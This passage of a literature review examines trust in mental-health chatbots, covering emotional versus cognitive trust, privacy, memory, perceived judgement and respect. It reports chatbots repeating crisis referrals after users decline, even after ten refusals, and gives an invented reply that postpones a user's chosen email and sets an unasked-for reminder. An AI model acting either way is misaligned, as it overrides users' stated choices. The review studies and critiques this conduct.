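Wysa gave students more control than Woebot, but by the codes that Xu and colleagues give for each student, 17 formed at least a slight bond with Woebot and only 9 with Wysa. We would expect the opposite if control were a major source of trust. However, a bond is not the same as trust, and the two tools differed in many other ways, including their humour and how often they started a conversation. The result therefore doesn't show that people prefer less control, but it does count against the idea that more control is always better.

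The interviews suggest that students wanted the amount of control that suited them at the time. One felt "very disregarded" when Woebot kept her on a topic she didn't want to discuss. Another had nothing to say and found Wysa's openness frustrating. A third wanted to start the conversation when he felt low but preferred the chatbot to suggest a topic on an ordinary day. Free typing also did more harm than good when Wysa misread what a student wrote.

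### Privacy from other people and privacy from companies

When people say a chatbot is private, they may mean that nobody they know will find out. In the diary study by Volpato and colleagues, 17 of the 24 participants valued being safe from judgement or from having their secrets passed on. One thought the assistant was unlikely to "spill information to someone without my permission". Only six worried about what companies might do with their data.

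A chatbot can easily provide one kind of privacy without the other. The woman in the example can be almost certain that it won't mention the dinner to her sister, even if the company keeps the conversation for years. The statements in the survey by Amat-Lefort and colleagues don't distinguish between the two kinds. High scores for privacy could therefore reflect relief at not having to tell a friend, and better data protection might do little to raise them.

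Concern about a company's commercial motives can still interrupt a user's bond with a chatbot, even when no data has leaked. One of the students in New Zealand had formed a bond with Wysa but briefly lost it when something reminded him that its developer needed good app store ratings. Warmth may also make people think about privacy. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), researchers asked about the benefits and drawbacks of AI empathy, and some participants brought up the risk of oversharing before anyone had mentioned privacy.

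Feeling safe is not enough to create a bond, however. Another student told Xu and colleagues that Woebot seemed very private and that she didn't worry about leaks, yet she formed no bond with either chatbot. Users may leave a chatbot that lacks privacy, but privacy may rarely be their reason for coming back.

Developers can change privacy settings more easily than they can change people's beliefs about machines. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) examines whether such controls affect people's willingness to disclose feelings to language-model chatbots. Users' views followed the same pattern whether the disclosure was about anxiety, depression or tension with another person, which suggests developers may not need different controls for each.

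### Memory and follow-through

The best support for the claim that warmth matters less comes from a coaching tool. *GROW* (Shah, Lalwani and Salam, 2026) describes a purpose-built chatbot that uses a language model to help students set goals and act on them. It asks students what matters to them, breaks their goals into small steps, puts check-ins in their calendars and shows their progress on a dashboard. Thirty undergraduates tried it for a week, with use required for the first four days and optional after that. The researchers did not invite anyone with more severe symptoms of depression.

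Students said they trusted the coach when it followed up on what they had told it. One was pleased that it remembered her midterm exams and asked how she was coping. Others complained that it set goals but did not adapt them, or that it repeated itself. Shah and colleagues conclude that trust failed when the coach did not follow through or was too general, and that students did not complain of too little empathy.

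That conclusion is plausible for a coach, whose main job is to help people keep to their plans, but less certain for a chatbot that someone writes to after a bad evening. The students also called the coach "robotic" and "shallow", which could easily be complaints about coldness. The findings on trust come from written comments, and no comparison group used a warmer coach with a worse memory. Eleven students kept using GROW every day once they were free to stop, and eight gave it up. The most common reason for using it less was a heavy workload, so the drop in use is weak evidence about trust.

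Memory is also hard to separate from warmth. One student in New Zealand felt that Woebot "remembered and cared" when it brought up something he had said earlier. People remember what matters to them, so a user may well take a remembered detail as a sign of concern, even if the software only retrieved it. Reliability can involve warmth too. Another student found Woebot comforting one day and more like a teacher the next, and wanted its empathy to be consistent. Personalisation in the survey may therefore capture some of the warmth that the service view leaves out.

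*Tailored to you* (2026) tested over five days whether people tell more to a chatbot that remembers them, as would be expected if memory builds trust. Some participants talked to a model that had summaries of their previous conversations, some to a model that had their answers to an earlier survey, and others to a model with neither. People reported slightly deeper and more intimate conversations as the days went by, but those whose model remembered them did not report disclosing more than the rest. They may have mentioned more personal details without feeling that they had opened up more.

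Five days may be too short for memory to matter, and disclosure is only one sign of trust. Still, this is the most direct test of the claim, and it suggests that some of what users credit to memory comes from spending time with the chatbot. Surveys and interviews can't separate the effects of memory and time, because a chatbot that remembers a lot about someone has usually talked to them a lot.

How a chatbot uses its memory may matter more than whether it has one. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes between keeping what a user has disclosed and using it appropriately. If the woman asks for a quick recipe and the chatbot replies that a calm dinner would be good after what happened with her son, it has remembered correctly, but she may feel watched. The example also shows a conflict within the service view, because a chatbot can follow up on her troubles only if it keeps some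 record of them, and some users would trust it more if it kept none.

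## Whether emotional and cognitive trust are two different things

Emotional and cognitive trust in a chatbot could be two different things or a single good impression. Arguments about whether warmth or privacy matters more usually assume they are different. If they are a single impression, a kinder manner would raise a user's trust in the advice as much as better advice would, and it wouldn't matter much which questionnaire a researcher picked.

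### What would show a difference

Emotional and cognitive trust would clearly be different if they had separate causes, for example if accurate advice raised cognitive trust and an attentive manner raised emotional trust. Separate effects would also be good evidence, such as cognitive trust leading people to follow advice and emotional trust leading them to disclose more. Researchers could also follow the same users for some weeks to see whether one kind of trust rises while the other stays flat.

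The two factors in the scale by Shang and colleagues are closely correlated, but that doesn't settle whether emotional and cognitive trust are different things. Height and weight are also correlated, yet they are different things, since a diet can change a person's weight without changing their height.

If a kind reply raises emotional trust scores but not cognitive trust scores, the two kinds of trust may still not be distinct. The cognitive questionnaire may be less sensitive, or people may already have rated the chatbot near the top of the scale. A double dissociation, in which one change affects emotional trust more than cognitive trust and another change does the reverse, is more convincing evidence that they differ.

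### How people explain their own trust

In spring 2024, Wang, Wang and colleagues surveyed 159 people, mostly young adults, about using chatbots for social anxiety, an intense fear of social situations and of being judged in them (*Understanding Attitudes and Trust of Generative AI Chatbots for Social Anxiety Support*, 2025). The survey covered both general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and purpose-built tools. People who trusted chatbots more were more willing to use them for social anxiety, with a rank correlation of .30. Median trust on a five-point scale was 2.83 among the unwilling, 3.17 among the undecided and 3.42 among the willing.

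People with severe or very severe symptoms also had at least three times the odds of giving a more willing answer than people with no symptoms, while mild and moderate symptoms made no reliable difference. This result concerns willingness rather than trust, and the willingness is mostly hypothetical, because only 9 of the 111 people with signs of social anxiety had ever turned to a chatbot for it.

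The survey had one trust score, made from six statements about matters such as accuracy, data security and acting in the user's best interest. All six loaded on a single factor. This is weak evidence that there is only one kind of trust, because at most two of the statements (on acting in the user's best interest and understanding their needs) could have belonged to an emotional factor, and a factor analysis can hardly detect a factor from so few statements.

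The contrast between emotional and cognitive trust comes from interviews with 17 respondents. Those with severe symptoms talked mainly about comfort. One would rehearse what to say before seeing a therapist but felt no fear of judgement with a chatbot. Another named the chatbot Alyssa, told it they were friends and compared it to an older sister. Interviewees with milder symptoms talked more about chatbots' invented references and poor memory.

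Wang and colleagues conclude that severe symptoms make emotional trust more important. However, the interviewees who stressed emotional connection had also used chatbots for their anxiety, while those with milder symptoms mostly had not. People who have never confided in a chatbot have had little chance to be comforted by one, however severe their symptoms. No one in the comparison had severe symptoms but no experience with chatbots, so the interviews don't show whether symptoms or experience explains the difference.

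People who give different reasons for their trust may still have the same kind of trust. The interviewee who named the chatbot Alyssa linked comfort with credibility, saying that people who feel connected are "more inclined to accept and believe what the other person says".

### A stronger bond without more trust

Better evidence would come from a person who trusts a chatbot emotionally but not cognitively, or the reverse. In *Collective Voice*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) found several such people among 26 women with eating disorders. Each woman used two chatbots built for research, each for ten days, in random order. Both ran on GPT-4 and gave similar support and advice. RecoveryTeller spoke as a peer who had recovered from an eating disorder, and it usually told a short first-person story before making a suggestion. WellnessBot spoke as a lay mentor without that history. The researchers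 told the women beforehand that RecoveryTeller's experiences were simulated.

Afterwards the women compared the two:

| What they compared | More from RecoveryTeller | More from WellnessBot | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Bond | 18 | 2 | 6 |
| Willingness to communicate | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Informational support | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| Trust | 7 | 5 | 14 |

Among the women who saw a difference, a split of 18 to 2 would almost never happen by chance, but splits of 16 to 8 or 6 to 11 could. The stories therefore strengthened the bond, but more than half of the women trusted both chatbots equally. Overall, 13 women preferred WellnessBot and 9 preferred RecoveryTeller, so the stronger bond did not decide which chatbot they liked better.

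The survey question about trust didn't specify which kind, so the evidence for the distinction again comes from interviews. Choi and colleagues separate emotional trust from "epistemic trust", a readiness to treat the chatbot's guidance as credible and relevant, which is close to cognitive trust. One woman said she could lean on RecoveryTeller more because it seemed to have been through the same thing, but she trusted it less for professional information. Another trusted it less because it kept saying its experiences were exactly like hers. A third asked for details of what it had gone through, got vague answers and began to doubt that it understood.

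For others, emotional trust seemed to grow into cognitive trust. One woman felt closer to RecoveryTeller from the start, and this closeness "gradually turned into a sense of trust" that extended to the tool's information.

That account is hard to interpret because a former patient may know which coping strategies work, so having recovered is a reason to trust someone's advice as well as a reason for sympathy. Some of the women believed that RecoveryTeller drew on the knowledge of many people who had recovered, and one expected useful advice from it for that reason. She could have trusted its advice solely because she judged it competent, not because of the bond. A fairer test would give the chatbot a warm manner that implies no extra knowledge.

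### Supportive and expert "thinking"

Cox and colleagues came closer to this by changing only what a chatbot displayed before it answered. Many assistants now show a few lines of "thinking" while the user waits. In this experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o write those lines to convey either emotional support or expertise, rather than to record how the model reached its answer.

The 234 American participants each described a habit they wanted to change and a recent situation that had stirred up a difficult feeling. They sent one message about each and got one reply. Before each reply, 77 people saw a panel for five seconds showing the AI's supportive thinking, such as an aim to provide "a safe and supportive environment". Another 80 saw thinking about providing reliable knowledge and expert guidance, and the remaining 77 saw no thinking. The AI followed the same instructions to write everyone's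 final suggestion, which was usually a sentence of practical advice.

| Average rating | Supportive thinking | Expert thinking | No thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional Responsiveness (0–100) | 49.10 | 39.17 | 35.21 |
| Understanding and Trust (0–100) | 65.36 | 71.62 | 61.72 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |
| Respect (1–7) | 5.51 | 5.49 | 5.26 |
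| Wish to talk again (1–7) | 4.36 | 4.24 | 3.79 |

The group that saw supportive thinking gave higher ratings for Emotional Responsiveness than both other groups, and higher ratings for warmth than the group that saw no thinking. The group that saw expert thinking gave higher ratings for Understanding and Trust than the group that saw none. Ratings for competence, respect and the wish to talk again did not differ reliably between the groups.

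This is nearly a double dissociation. The weak point is that Cox and colleagues report no significant difference in Understanding and Trust between the supportive and expert groups. But they analysed each score separately, and the better question is whether the two kinds of thinking had different effects on the two scores:

(49.10 − 39.17) − (65.36 − 71.62) = 16.19

If the two kinds of thinking differed only in how good an impression they made overall, this figure should be close to zero. A rough calculation from the published spreads, which cautiously assumes that a person's two scores are unrelated, gives a figure about 2.6 standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

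Comparing the same people across two types of problem also suggests that emotional and cognitive trust are different. Emotional Responsiveness was higher when participants wrote about feelings (45.44) than when they wrote about habits (36.88), while Understanding and Trust did not reliably change.

It is less certain that the scores measure emotional and cognitive trust. Understanding and Trust includes only one statement about trust, and the published results don't show how people answered it. If expertise had raised cognitive trust, we would also expect a clearer rise in competence. The panels may also have prompted some of the answers. Someone who has just read that the chatbot aims to be empathic, and is then asked whether it sympathised with her, can easily guess which answer the researchers expect.

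Disappointment may also have affected the scores. Some people who saw supportive thinking expected a tender reply and felt let down when they got a line of plain advice. If the reply had been as tender as they expected, their trust might have been higher and the gap between the two scores smaller.

In written comments, one person in the expert group found the chatbot competent and logical but would not necessarily want to discuss feelings with it. Another found its answer more credible because it contained no flattery, but one participant in the supportive group was more willing to listen when the tone was warmer. Warmth evidently made the advice more believable to some people and less so to others.

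### When warmth also raises cognitive trust

Other experiments show much more overlap between emotional and cognitive trust. Shang and colleagues had 44 people read a warmer and a colder reply to a lonely user. On a seven-point scale, the warmer reply scored 0.95 points higher on emotional trust (how kind the assistant seemed) and 0.80 points higher on cognitive trust (how reliable and competent it seemed).

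Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, found something similar with a robot instead of a chatbot. Eighty students took turns with a robotic dog to search for cubes that would help them crack a code. The dog was either good at finding useful cubes or found only one, and it was either attentive or aloof. The attentive dog followed the student around, danced when she found a useful cube and lowered its head when she didn't, while the aloof dog ignored her. A hidden operator controlled the dog.

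Afterwards the students answered questions adapted from McAllister's. Emotional trust averaged 3.5 out of 7 with the attentive dog and 2.4 with the aloof one, and the dog's skill made no reliable difference to it. Cognitive trust dropped only when the dog was both unskilled and aloof, and was about as high for an attentive dog that kept failing as for a skilled one.

Behaviour followed the same pattern. In a second task, the dog recommended answers to visual puzzles, and some of its answers were wrong. Students who had worked with the attentive but unskilled dog accepted its wrong answers about as often as students who had worked with a skilled dog.

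Skill affected only cognitive trust, while attentiveness affected both kinds. This half of a double dissociation suggests that the two are distinct but that emotional trust can increase cognitive trust. Research on trust between people more often describes the opposite order, in which emotional trust develops from cognitive trust. The regular users of general-purpose assistants who kept diaries also remembered checking an assistant's answers before they grew attached to it. The two orders could occur at different stages, or the diary writers may have forgotten how much an agreeable manner encouraged them to keep checking.

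The students had good reason to excuse the dog's mistakes, because the researchers had told them it was still in training. Some said it was trying its best, as they were. A user who expects a finished product may be less forgiving, especially if the mistake concerns her health.

Friendliness does not always increase trust. In *CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026), 628 Americans and then 3,646 people in four countries rated conversations between a simulated user and a chatbot. When the chatbot behaved like a companion, for example by validating the user or claiming a relationship with them, raters had less cognitive trust in it, but their emotional trust did not reliably change. The raters were onlookers, though, and a friendly remark can seem out of place to an onlooker even if the person it was meant for would have welcomed it.

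### Whether the two have different effects

If emotional trust matters in its own right, it should help predict what people do or intend after researchers account for cognitive trust. Shang and colleagues asked people how much they trusted an assistant overall and estimated how much each kind of trust contributed. For assistants that diagnosed illness, drove taxis, coached exercise or tutored students, the coefficient for cognitive trust was more than three times that for emotional trust (0.88 and 0.25). For the replies to the lonely user, the two were almost equal (0.55 and 0.49). Emotional trust seems to count for more when the user wants comfort, though the second estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 44 people and the two trust scores were closely related.

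Another of their experiments varied signs of warmth and signs of competence independently. Its 168 participants read conversations about a faulty Wi-Fi connection and about a conflict with another person. Warm wording clearly raised overall trust when the assistant showed little competence, but hardly affected it when competence was high. The robotic dog's attentiveness similarly compensated for poor performance.

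These results are about whether to rely on a system. The chatbot experiments did not test disclosure as an outcome, even though the workplace research suggests that the two kinds of trust are most likely to differ there.

In *Trust, Anxious Attachment, and Conversational AI Adoption Intentions in Digital Counseling*, Wu, Liew and Dorahy (2025) looked at a different emotional influence, attachment style, which is a person's habitual way of relating to people close to them. They surveyed 239 American adults who had never used AI for mental health support. Participants read a neutral news article about AI counselling, rated their trust in such counselling and said how likely they were to try it if they needed help.

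Trust and intention correlated at .77, and each extra point of trust multiplied the odds of a stronger intention by almost 14. Wu and colleagues call this dispositional trust, a general readiness to trust that exists before any experience. But participants had just read about AI counselling and were rating that service, so the score probably measures something closer to a first impression. The trust questionnaire also asked whether AI is competent and effective at providing mental support. Believing that it is gives people a good reason to try it, which may help explain why the correlation is so much higher than the .30 in the survey on social anxiety.

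People with high attachment anxiety worry that those they love do not love them back. After adjustment for age, gender and attachment avoidance (a tendency to keep others at a distance), they were slightly more likely to intend to use AI counselling, with odds 1.39 times as high for each additional point of attachment anxiety. Without adjustment, there was almost no relationship (.06). Attachment anxiety was unrelated to trust (−.02).

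If the small effect is real, anxious people may turn to a chatbot because they want reassurance, without trusting it more than others do. This could also explain the greater willingness of people with severe social anxiety. Needing emotional support is different from emotional trust, and the two are easy to confuse in a study that measures only willingness.

### One impression or several

In the survey of chatbot users in seven countries, empathy and humanlikeness merged into one factor, which suggests that users make fewer distinctions among their impressions than researchers do. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites a similar finding that people who see a chatbot as personalised also tend to see it as warm and competent.

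People can give a chatbot similar ratings on different qualities because those qualities tend to occur together. A company that works on its chatbot's memory probably also works on its politeness and accuracy, so people who rate the chatbot they use at home have little occasion to tell these qualities apart. To find out whether they can, researchers have to vary the qualities independently.

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, studied 115 people, mostly students, who talked to a general-purpose chatbot about biology, history, healthy living or relationships. For about half of them, the researchers set the chatbot's warmth and competence to low, medium or high in every combination. Raising competence from low to high increased trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale but did not reliably make the chatbot seem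 more human. The same change in warmth increased trust by only 0.6 points and made the chatbot seem 1.3 points more human.

For the other participants, Kadambi and colleagues varied two kinds of empathy in the chatbot's replies. Replies that showed understanding of the person's state of mind raised trust by about half a point. Replies that expressed shared feeling made the chatbot seem more human but had no detectable effect on trust. People can therefore distinguish how human a chatbot seems from how trustworthy it seems when the two don't occur together.

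The experiment had only one general rating of trust, which some people may have understood as trust in the information. Competence also made people feel closer to the chatbot, so even in this experiment a mostly cognitive quality had an emotional effect. In the seven-country survey, the trust score was closely linked to the privacy score, which partly measured emotional trust. This is a better sign that users merged emotional and cognitive trust than the fact that they merged empathy with humanlikeness, which is a different distinction.

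On balance, the evidence suggests that emotional and cognitive trust are distinct but overlap, and that they influence each other unequally. An attentive manner often raises both, while skill or expertise raises cognitive trust more than emotional trust. But the clearest example of this comes from a study of a robotic dog, and most of the chatbot experiments measured perceived empathy or general trust on a single rating, not whether users themselves felt safe.

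### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could repeat the robotic dog experiment with a chatbot instead, recruiting people who want help with a real but mild problem. Each of four groups would use a different version for a couple of weeks: accurate and attentive, accurate but aloof, error-prone but attentive, or error-prone and aloof.

Choosing the mistakes is hard because most errors about a user's life also show a failure to listen, as when the woman who shouted at her son gets a reply about her daughter. This overlap may be one reason why the two kinds of trust seem so entangled in emotional support. The researchers would have to use errors about something neutral and harmless, such as the date the clocks change, and correct them afterwards. They should also run a pilot study to check that people notice the errors about as easily as the aloofness, because otherwise the more obvious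 change could appear to cause the whole effect.

Questions about emotional trust should be about the user, for instance whether she feels safe telling the chatbot something embarrassing. Questions about cognitive trust should be about the chatbot's accuracy and honesty, and no question should count towards both. The researchers would also need to measure two behaviours, reliance and disclosure. They could measure reliance by counting how often people accept the chatbot's answers to puzzles. To measure disclosure, they could include personal questions that people are free to skip, and have readers who don't know which version each person used judge how much the answers reveal.

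If there is only one kind of trust, accuracy and attentiveness should each affect reliance and disclosure in roughly the same proportion. If there are two independent kinds, accuracy should affect only reliance, and attentiveness should affect only disclosure. The results with the dog suggest instead that attentiveness affects both, while accuracy affects only reliance.

A lapse by the tool late in the study would test whether one kind of trust can fall without the other. In the second week, some people who had used the accurate and attentive version would get a wrong fact from it, and others would get a curt reply to something personal. If the wrong fact led people to check its answers but not to confide less, and the curt reply led them to confide less but not to check its answers, that would be strong evidence that emotional and cognitive trust are different.

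## Whether users feel respected or judged

People often say they can tell a chatbot things they would hide from another person, because software cannot judge them. If they are right, chatbots have an advantage in emotional trust, which should matter most for stigmatised problems. Yet in experiments published in December 2025, people found the same conversation more judgemental when they thought a chatbot had conducted it. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because people mean more than one thing by "being judged".

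### The "emotional sanctuary"

Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people in eight countries in early 2024 for *It happened to be the perfect thing*. All had talked to a chatbot about their mental health at least three times, for 20 minutes or more each time. Most used Pi, a chatbot from Inflection, and several used ChatGPT. A majority found their chatbot understanding, patient, kind and non-judgemental, and liked that it expected nothing in return. Siddals and colleagues call this an "emotional sanctuary".

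One user, a 24-year-old American, felt safer with the chatbot than with friends or therapists. But she said she didn't really trust its advice, so she seems to have had emotional trust without much cognitive trust.

Users of AI companions give similar reasons in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026). One felt safer telling the AI certain things because people would judge them for oversharing. Another held back less than they might with a therapist. In both sets of interviews, the relief comes partly from avoiding consequences, since a friend who hears something shameful may think less of the speaker for years or repeat it. Cox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that fits this explanation, in which a chatbot seemed less judgemental when it presented itself as unable to remember its users.

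*Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Shibuya, 2026), which analysed survey answers from 2,400 people, suggests that seeing an AI as non-human may reduce the worry about being evaluated. People who saw the AI as clearly non-human and also felt that its replies matched the logic of their own thinking had 11.35 times the odds of having made a deep disclosure to it, compared with a baseline group. Because this figure compares odds, it overstates how much more likely they were to disclose. If 10% of the baseline group had done so, about 56% of the other group would have.

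The difference is still large, but it combines two perceptions, so it can't show how much seeing the AI as non-human contributed. The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because someone who has told a chatbot a great deal has had more chances to notice that its replies match how they think.

People who felt judged by a chatbot have probably stopped using it, so the interviews are likely to miss them. Siddals and colleagues' participants were unpaid volunteers, and most were comfortable with technology and had milder conditions. Even so, most were frustrated with how the chatbots listened. Some got advice before they felt fully heard, and one complained that chatbots "always jump to the solution".

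### When a safety script interrupts

Many chatbots have safety guardrails that respond to signs of serious distress with a prewritten warning or a referral to professional help. Most of the people Siddals and colleagues interviewed said these responses had disrupted the sanctuary they found in the chatbot. Some thought the interruption was merely awkward, but others felt rejected when they most needed someone. An 18-year-old in Britain compared it to losing the last chance to talk to people. A 25-year-old American couldn't see why the chatbot had flagged his message and began to avoid anything that might set off the guardrail again.

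A 24-year-old Czech woman told her chatbot that she was depressed, and it urged her to speak to a professional. She answered that she had already called the local crisis line and it hadn't helped. The chatbot kept repeating that it was only an AI and not as good as a living person. She wanted "some acceptance and warm hug" and had to argue with the chatbot to get it.

The problem there was closer to disrespect than coldness, because she had given a reason for declining the referral and the reply took no account of it. In these interviews, feeling rejected by guardrails was the closest anyone came to describing harm. But that feeling doesn't show that the referral was a mistake, since a person in danger may resent help they need.

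Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, use the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the harm a safety measure causes when it cuts off an emotional conversation without any transition. They point out that a clinician who has to restrict a patient in a crisis normally explains why and stays involved. Their article is a viewpoint that contributes more argument than data, and its evidence is mostly quotations from Siddals and colleagues' interviews and one anonymised social media post.

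Ni and Yang propose a gentler procedure. The chatbot would explain early on that it has safety rules. If a message triggered one, it would acknowledge the person's feelings, say plainly that a rule limits what it can discuss, and offer two to four options, such as drafting a message to someone they trust. It would also make clear that the limit comes from its design, not from anything the person did. Nobody has yet tested whether this leaves people feeling less rejected. Some of the suggested wording may backfire. For example, the phrase "safe for both of us" implies that the software could get hurt.

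Chatbots have changed since those interviews. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 general-purpose models in September 2026 with 2,550 scripted conversations. In each, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. All the models recommended help, nearly always in their first reply.

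After that, the models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped the referral at the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating it through an average of 9.94 refusals out of ten. Across all the models, 27% of conversations still contained a referral after the tenth refusal, so the circle the Czech woman described still occurs.

A model that keeps urging a user to seek outside help after they refuse does not take their answer into account. A model that stops may be respecting their choice or leaving them without help they need, though the Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. It might be better to ask what is keeping the person from seeking help, but only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help (2.0%) did so. Models that stopped urging outside help sooner also more often presented themselves as the user's source of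 support, which may feel accepting but doesn't connect the person with anyone else.

All but the three most persistent models offered to continue the conversation in at least 82.5% of their replies after a refusal. Outright rejection may therefore be rarer than it was in early 2024. However, Nepal and colleagues tested the models without the extra safety layers that consumer apps may add. They also tested them without real users, so they could not measure whether people felt rejected or relieved.

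### The same screening under two labels

The most direct evidence on perceived judgement is about mental health screening, in which people answer questions to help a service work out whether they may need care. For *Judgmental Bot* (2025), Raimi, Kim and colleagues ran four experiments and then 41 in-depth interviews. Sezgin Ayabakan, one of the researchers, says in Temple University's *Study questions whether chatbots are more judgmental than their human counterparts* (2025) that the team expected people to open up more to a machine, because nobody trains machines to judge people.

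Participants watched a video of a text conversation between a patient and an agent. The researchers told some that the agent was a human mental healthcare professional and others that it was an AI, and kept everything else in the video the same. The samples ranged from 290 to 1,105 people, according to Temple University.

In all four experiments, people found the agent more judgemental when they believed it was an AI. Those who found it more judgemental were less willing to use the service, to disclose information to it and to follow its recommendations.

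Interviewees described being judgemental as judging too quickly, without properly understanding the problem. They thought a chatbot was less able than a human professional to understand a person's emotional and social situation and to make them feel heard and validated. Suppose the agent tells a patient who sleeps badly and has stopped seeing friends that her answers suggest depression. Viewers who think the agent is a human professional may assume the remark draws on years of meeting people in the same state, while those who think it is a chatbot may assume the software has matched a few answers to a label.

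Ayabakan adds that people usually judge human professionals for what they do, but judge chatbots for what they cannot do. If so, a chatbot can seem judgemental even when it has written nothing harsh. This supports the relational view that people value the same words less when they doubt that anyone understood them.

### How much the experiments show

A halo effect may have inflated the link between perceived judgement and willingness. The researchers varied the label but not how judgemental the agent was, so viewers who disliked the idea of AI screening could have rated the agent poorly on everything.

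Part of the explanation is also nearly circular. If "judgemental" means reaching conclusions without understanding, then a chatbot that seems unable to understand is judgemental almost by definition. Being heard and validated adds more to the explanation, because a person can feel understood without feeling validated.

The biggest limitation is that participants watched someone else's screening. They had disclosed nothing, so they couldn't feel judged and had to imagine how the patient felt. They were also more likely than a patient to rely on general beliefs about AI, because they hadn't had the conversation themselves. The patient might have been too relieved at saying something aloud to care about the label, or she might have minded it far more than the participants did.

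Screening may also be a hard case for a chatbot because its purpose is to reach a conclusion from a limited number of answers, which is close to what the interviewees complained about. A person who writes to a chatbot about a bad evening usually isn't expecting to be assessed.

The topic probably matters too. Alan Dennis, another of the researchers, had earlier worked on a similar experiment on COVID-19 screening, in which 371 people watched a hotline session with either a chatbot or a human agent (Dennis, 2020). When participants thought the chatbot and the human were equally able, they viewed the chatbot just as favourably or more so. Checking someone for a fever and a cough takes little emotional understanding, so a chatbot's lack of it matters less.

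### Two ways of being judged

Users in the interviews who say that a chatbot won't judge them mostly mean that it won't condemn them, think less of them or tell anyone. For the people who watched the screening videos, judging meant reaching conclusions too soon. A listener can do either without the other. A doctor, for example, may decide what is wrong before the patient has finished speaking without condemning the patient.

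So the same user can find a chatbot non-judgemental in one sense and judgemental in the other. Most participants in the interviews called their chatbots non-judgemental, but the person who complained that chatbots jump to the solution described much the same fault as the people who watched the videos. Participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* also separated the two to some extent, counting a non-judgemental tone and listening without immediately offering solutions as separate signs of empathy.

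The experiments also used a different comparison from the one users often make. Users often compare a chatbot with the people in their lives, who may gossip or lose patience, whereas the experiments compared it with a professional, whose job includes not condemning patients. A user could reasonably expect less judgement from a chatbot than from her sister, but more than from a therapist. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people who chose to talk to an AI expected less judgement from it than from a human partner, who was not a therapist.

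Users can feel unjudged even when a chatbot disagrees with them. Siddals and colleagues interviewed one user who noticed that his chatbot never challenged him and always took his side. Another was shocked when her companion app told her that she had become cynical, but on reflection she thought it was right. She doesn't seem to have felt condemned, perhaps because the criticism fitted what she had told the app and so could be taken as evidence that it had listened.

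If the complaint is about hasty conclusions, a kinder tone won't solve it. In TechTarget's *Rewrites needed as patients say mental health chatbots are judgmental*, Ryan Raimi, first author on the screening experiments, suggests that developers remove replies like "I know how you feel", since a chatbot doesn't know. He suggests it could instead admit that it has not had the experience, then offer a solution based on what has helped other people.

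The admission fits the finding that expressions of shared feeling lose value when readers think an AI wrote them. Going straight to a solution seems riskier, because users already complain about this. A chatbot that first asked a question or two, and then checked that it had understood, would address the complaint more directly. The experiments don't show whether this would work, because they never varied the conversation.

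### What respectful treatment could require

Alberts and colleagues try to say what respect would demand of a conversational system beyond not judging the user. They start from recognition respect, which is owed to everyone as a person. They focus on whether the system's behaviour treats people as they should be treated, and set aside whether software can hold an attitude of respect.

To make this specific, they draw on self-determination theory, a theory of motivation in which people do worse when others undermine their basic needs. From those needs, and from similar ideas in philosophy and healthcare, they derive three classes of duties: to affirm a person's autonomy, competence and self-worth.

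In another invented exchange, the woman who shouted at her son comes back a week later. She has decided to tell his school about the trouble at home and asks for help with an email to his teacher. The chatbot calls her an amazing, brave mum and says it is so sorry she is so overwhelmed. It suggests leaving the email until she feels stronger, starts a breathing exercise and says it has set a reminder to check on her tomorrow.

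Every sentence of this reply is kind, and an onlooker might well rate it highly for warmth. By the standards that Alberts and colleagues propose, it fails in all three respects:

| What the system should affirm | Examples of the duties | How the warm reply fails |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Don't steer people unduly, or act for them without permission | It puts off an email she had decided to send and sets a reminder she didn't ask for |
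| Competence | Wait until people ask for extra help, and don't talk down to them | It assumes she isn't up to writing an email and praises her as one might praise a child |
| Self-worth | Take what people say seriously, and don't brush off requests or change the subject | It responds to how she felt last week and ignores what she wants today |

Alberts and colleagues call this kind of harm covert, because the words look neutral or even positive and offend only in context. They compare it with a common complaint of disabled adults, that people praise them lavishly for ordinary achievements and rush to help without asking.

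A respectful reply could be plain. The chatbot might draft four sentences to the teacher and ask the mother whether she wants to mention her son's behaviour at dinner. This reply would be less warm than the first, but it would leave her in charge of the email. If she had written that she couldn't face the school and didn't know what to do, comforting her might have been the respectful response. For this reason, Alberts and colleagues offer the duties as prompts for thinking about a situation rather than fixed rules.

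The duties can also conflict. One is to remember sensitive subjects so as not to upset the person again, but a chatbot may seem less judgemental when people think it remembers nothing. In the email exchange, memory is part of the problem because the chatbot treats the woman as if she were still as exhausted as she was a week ago. Alberts and colleagues suggest letting users see and correct a system's picture of them, which would help here.

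Safety is a harder conflict to resolve because a chatbot that waited for people to request help could fail someone in danger. It sometimes has to raise the subject uninvited, but it can do so respectfully by explaining why, asking what the person has already tried and changing its suggestion based on the answer. Alberts and colleagues also think that a system should express regret only if its later behaviour can reflect it. A chatbot that apologised to the Czech woman for the crisis line's failure and then recommended the same line again would not meet that standard.

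These duties are based on research into how people treat each other, but few experiments have tested whether users feel more respected by a chatbot that follows these duties.

### How little anyone has asked users about respect

Direct evidence on perceived respect comes mostly from single questions. Cox and colleagues found no reliable effect of a chatbot's displayed "thinking" on ratings of respect, but they also collected written comments. Some people who saw the emotionally supportive version called the idea of a chatbot expressing support "patronizing" or "inauthentic". Others felt that the chatbot cared about them, and such opposite reactions could easily cancel out in an average rating.

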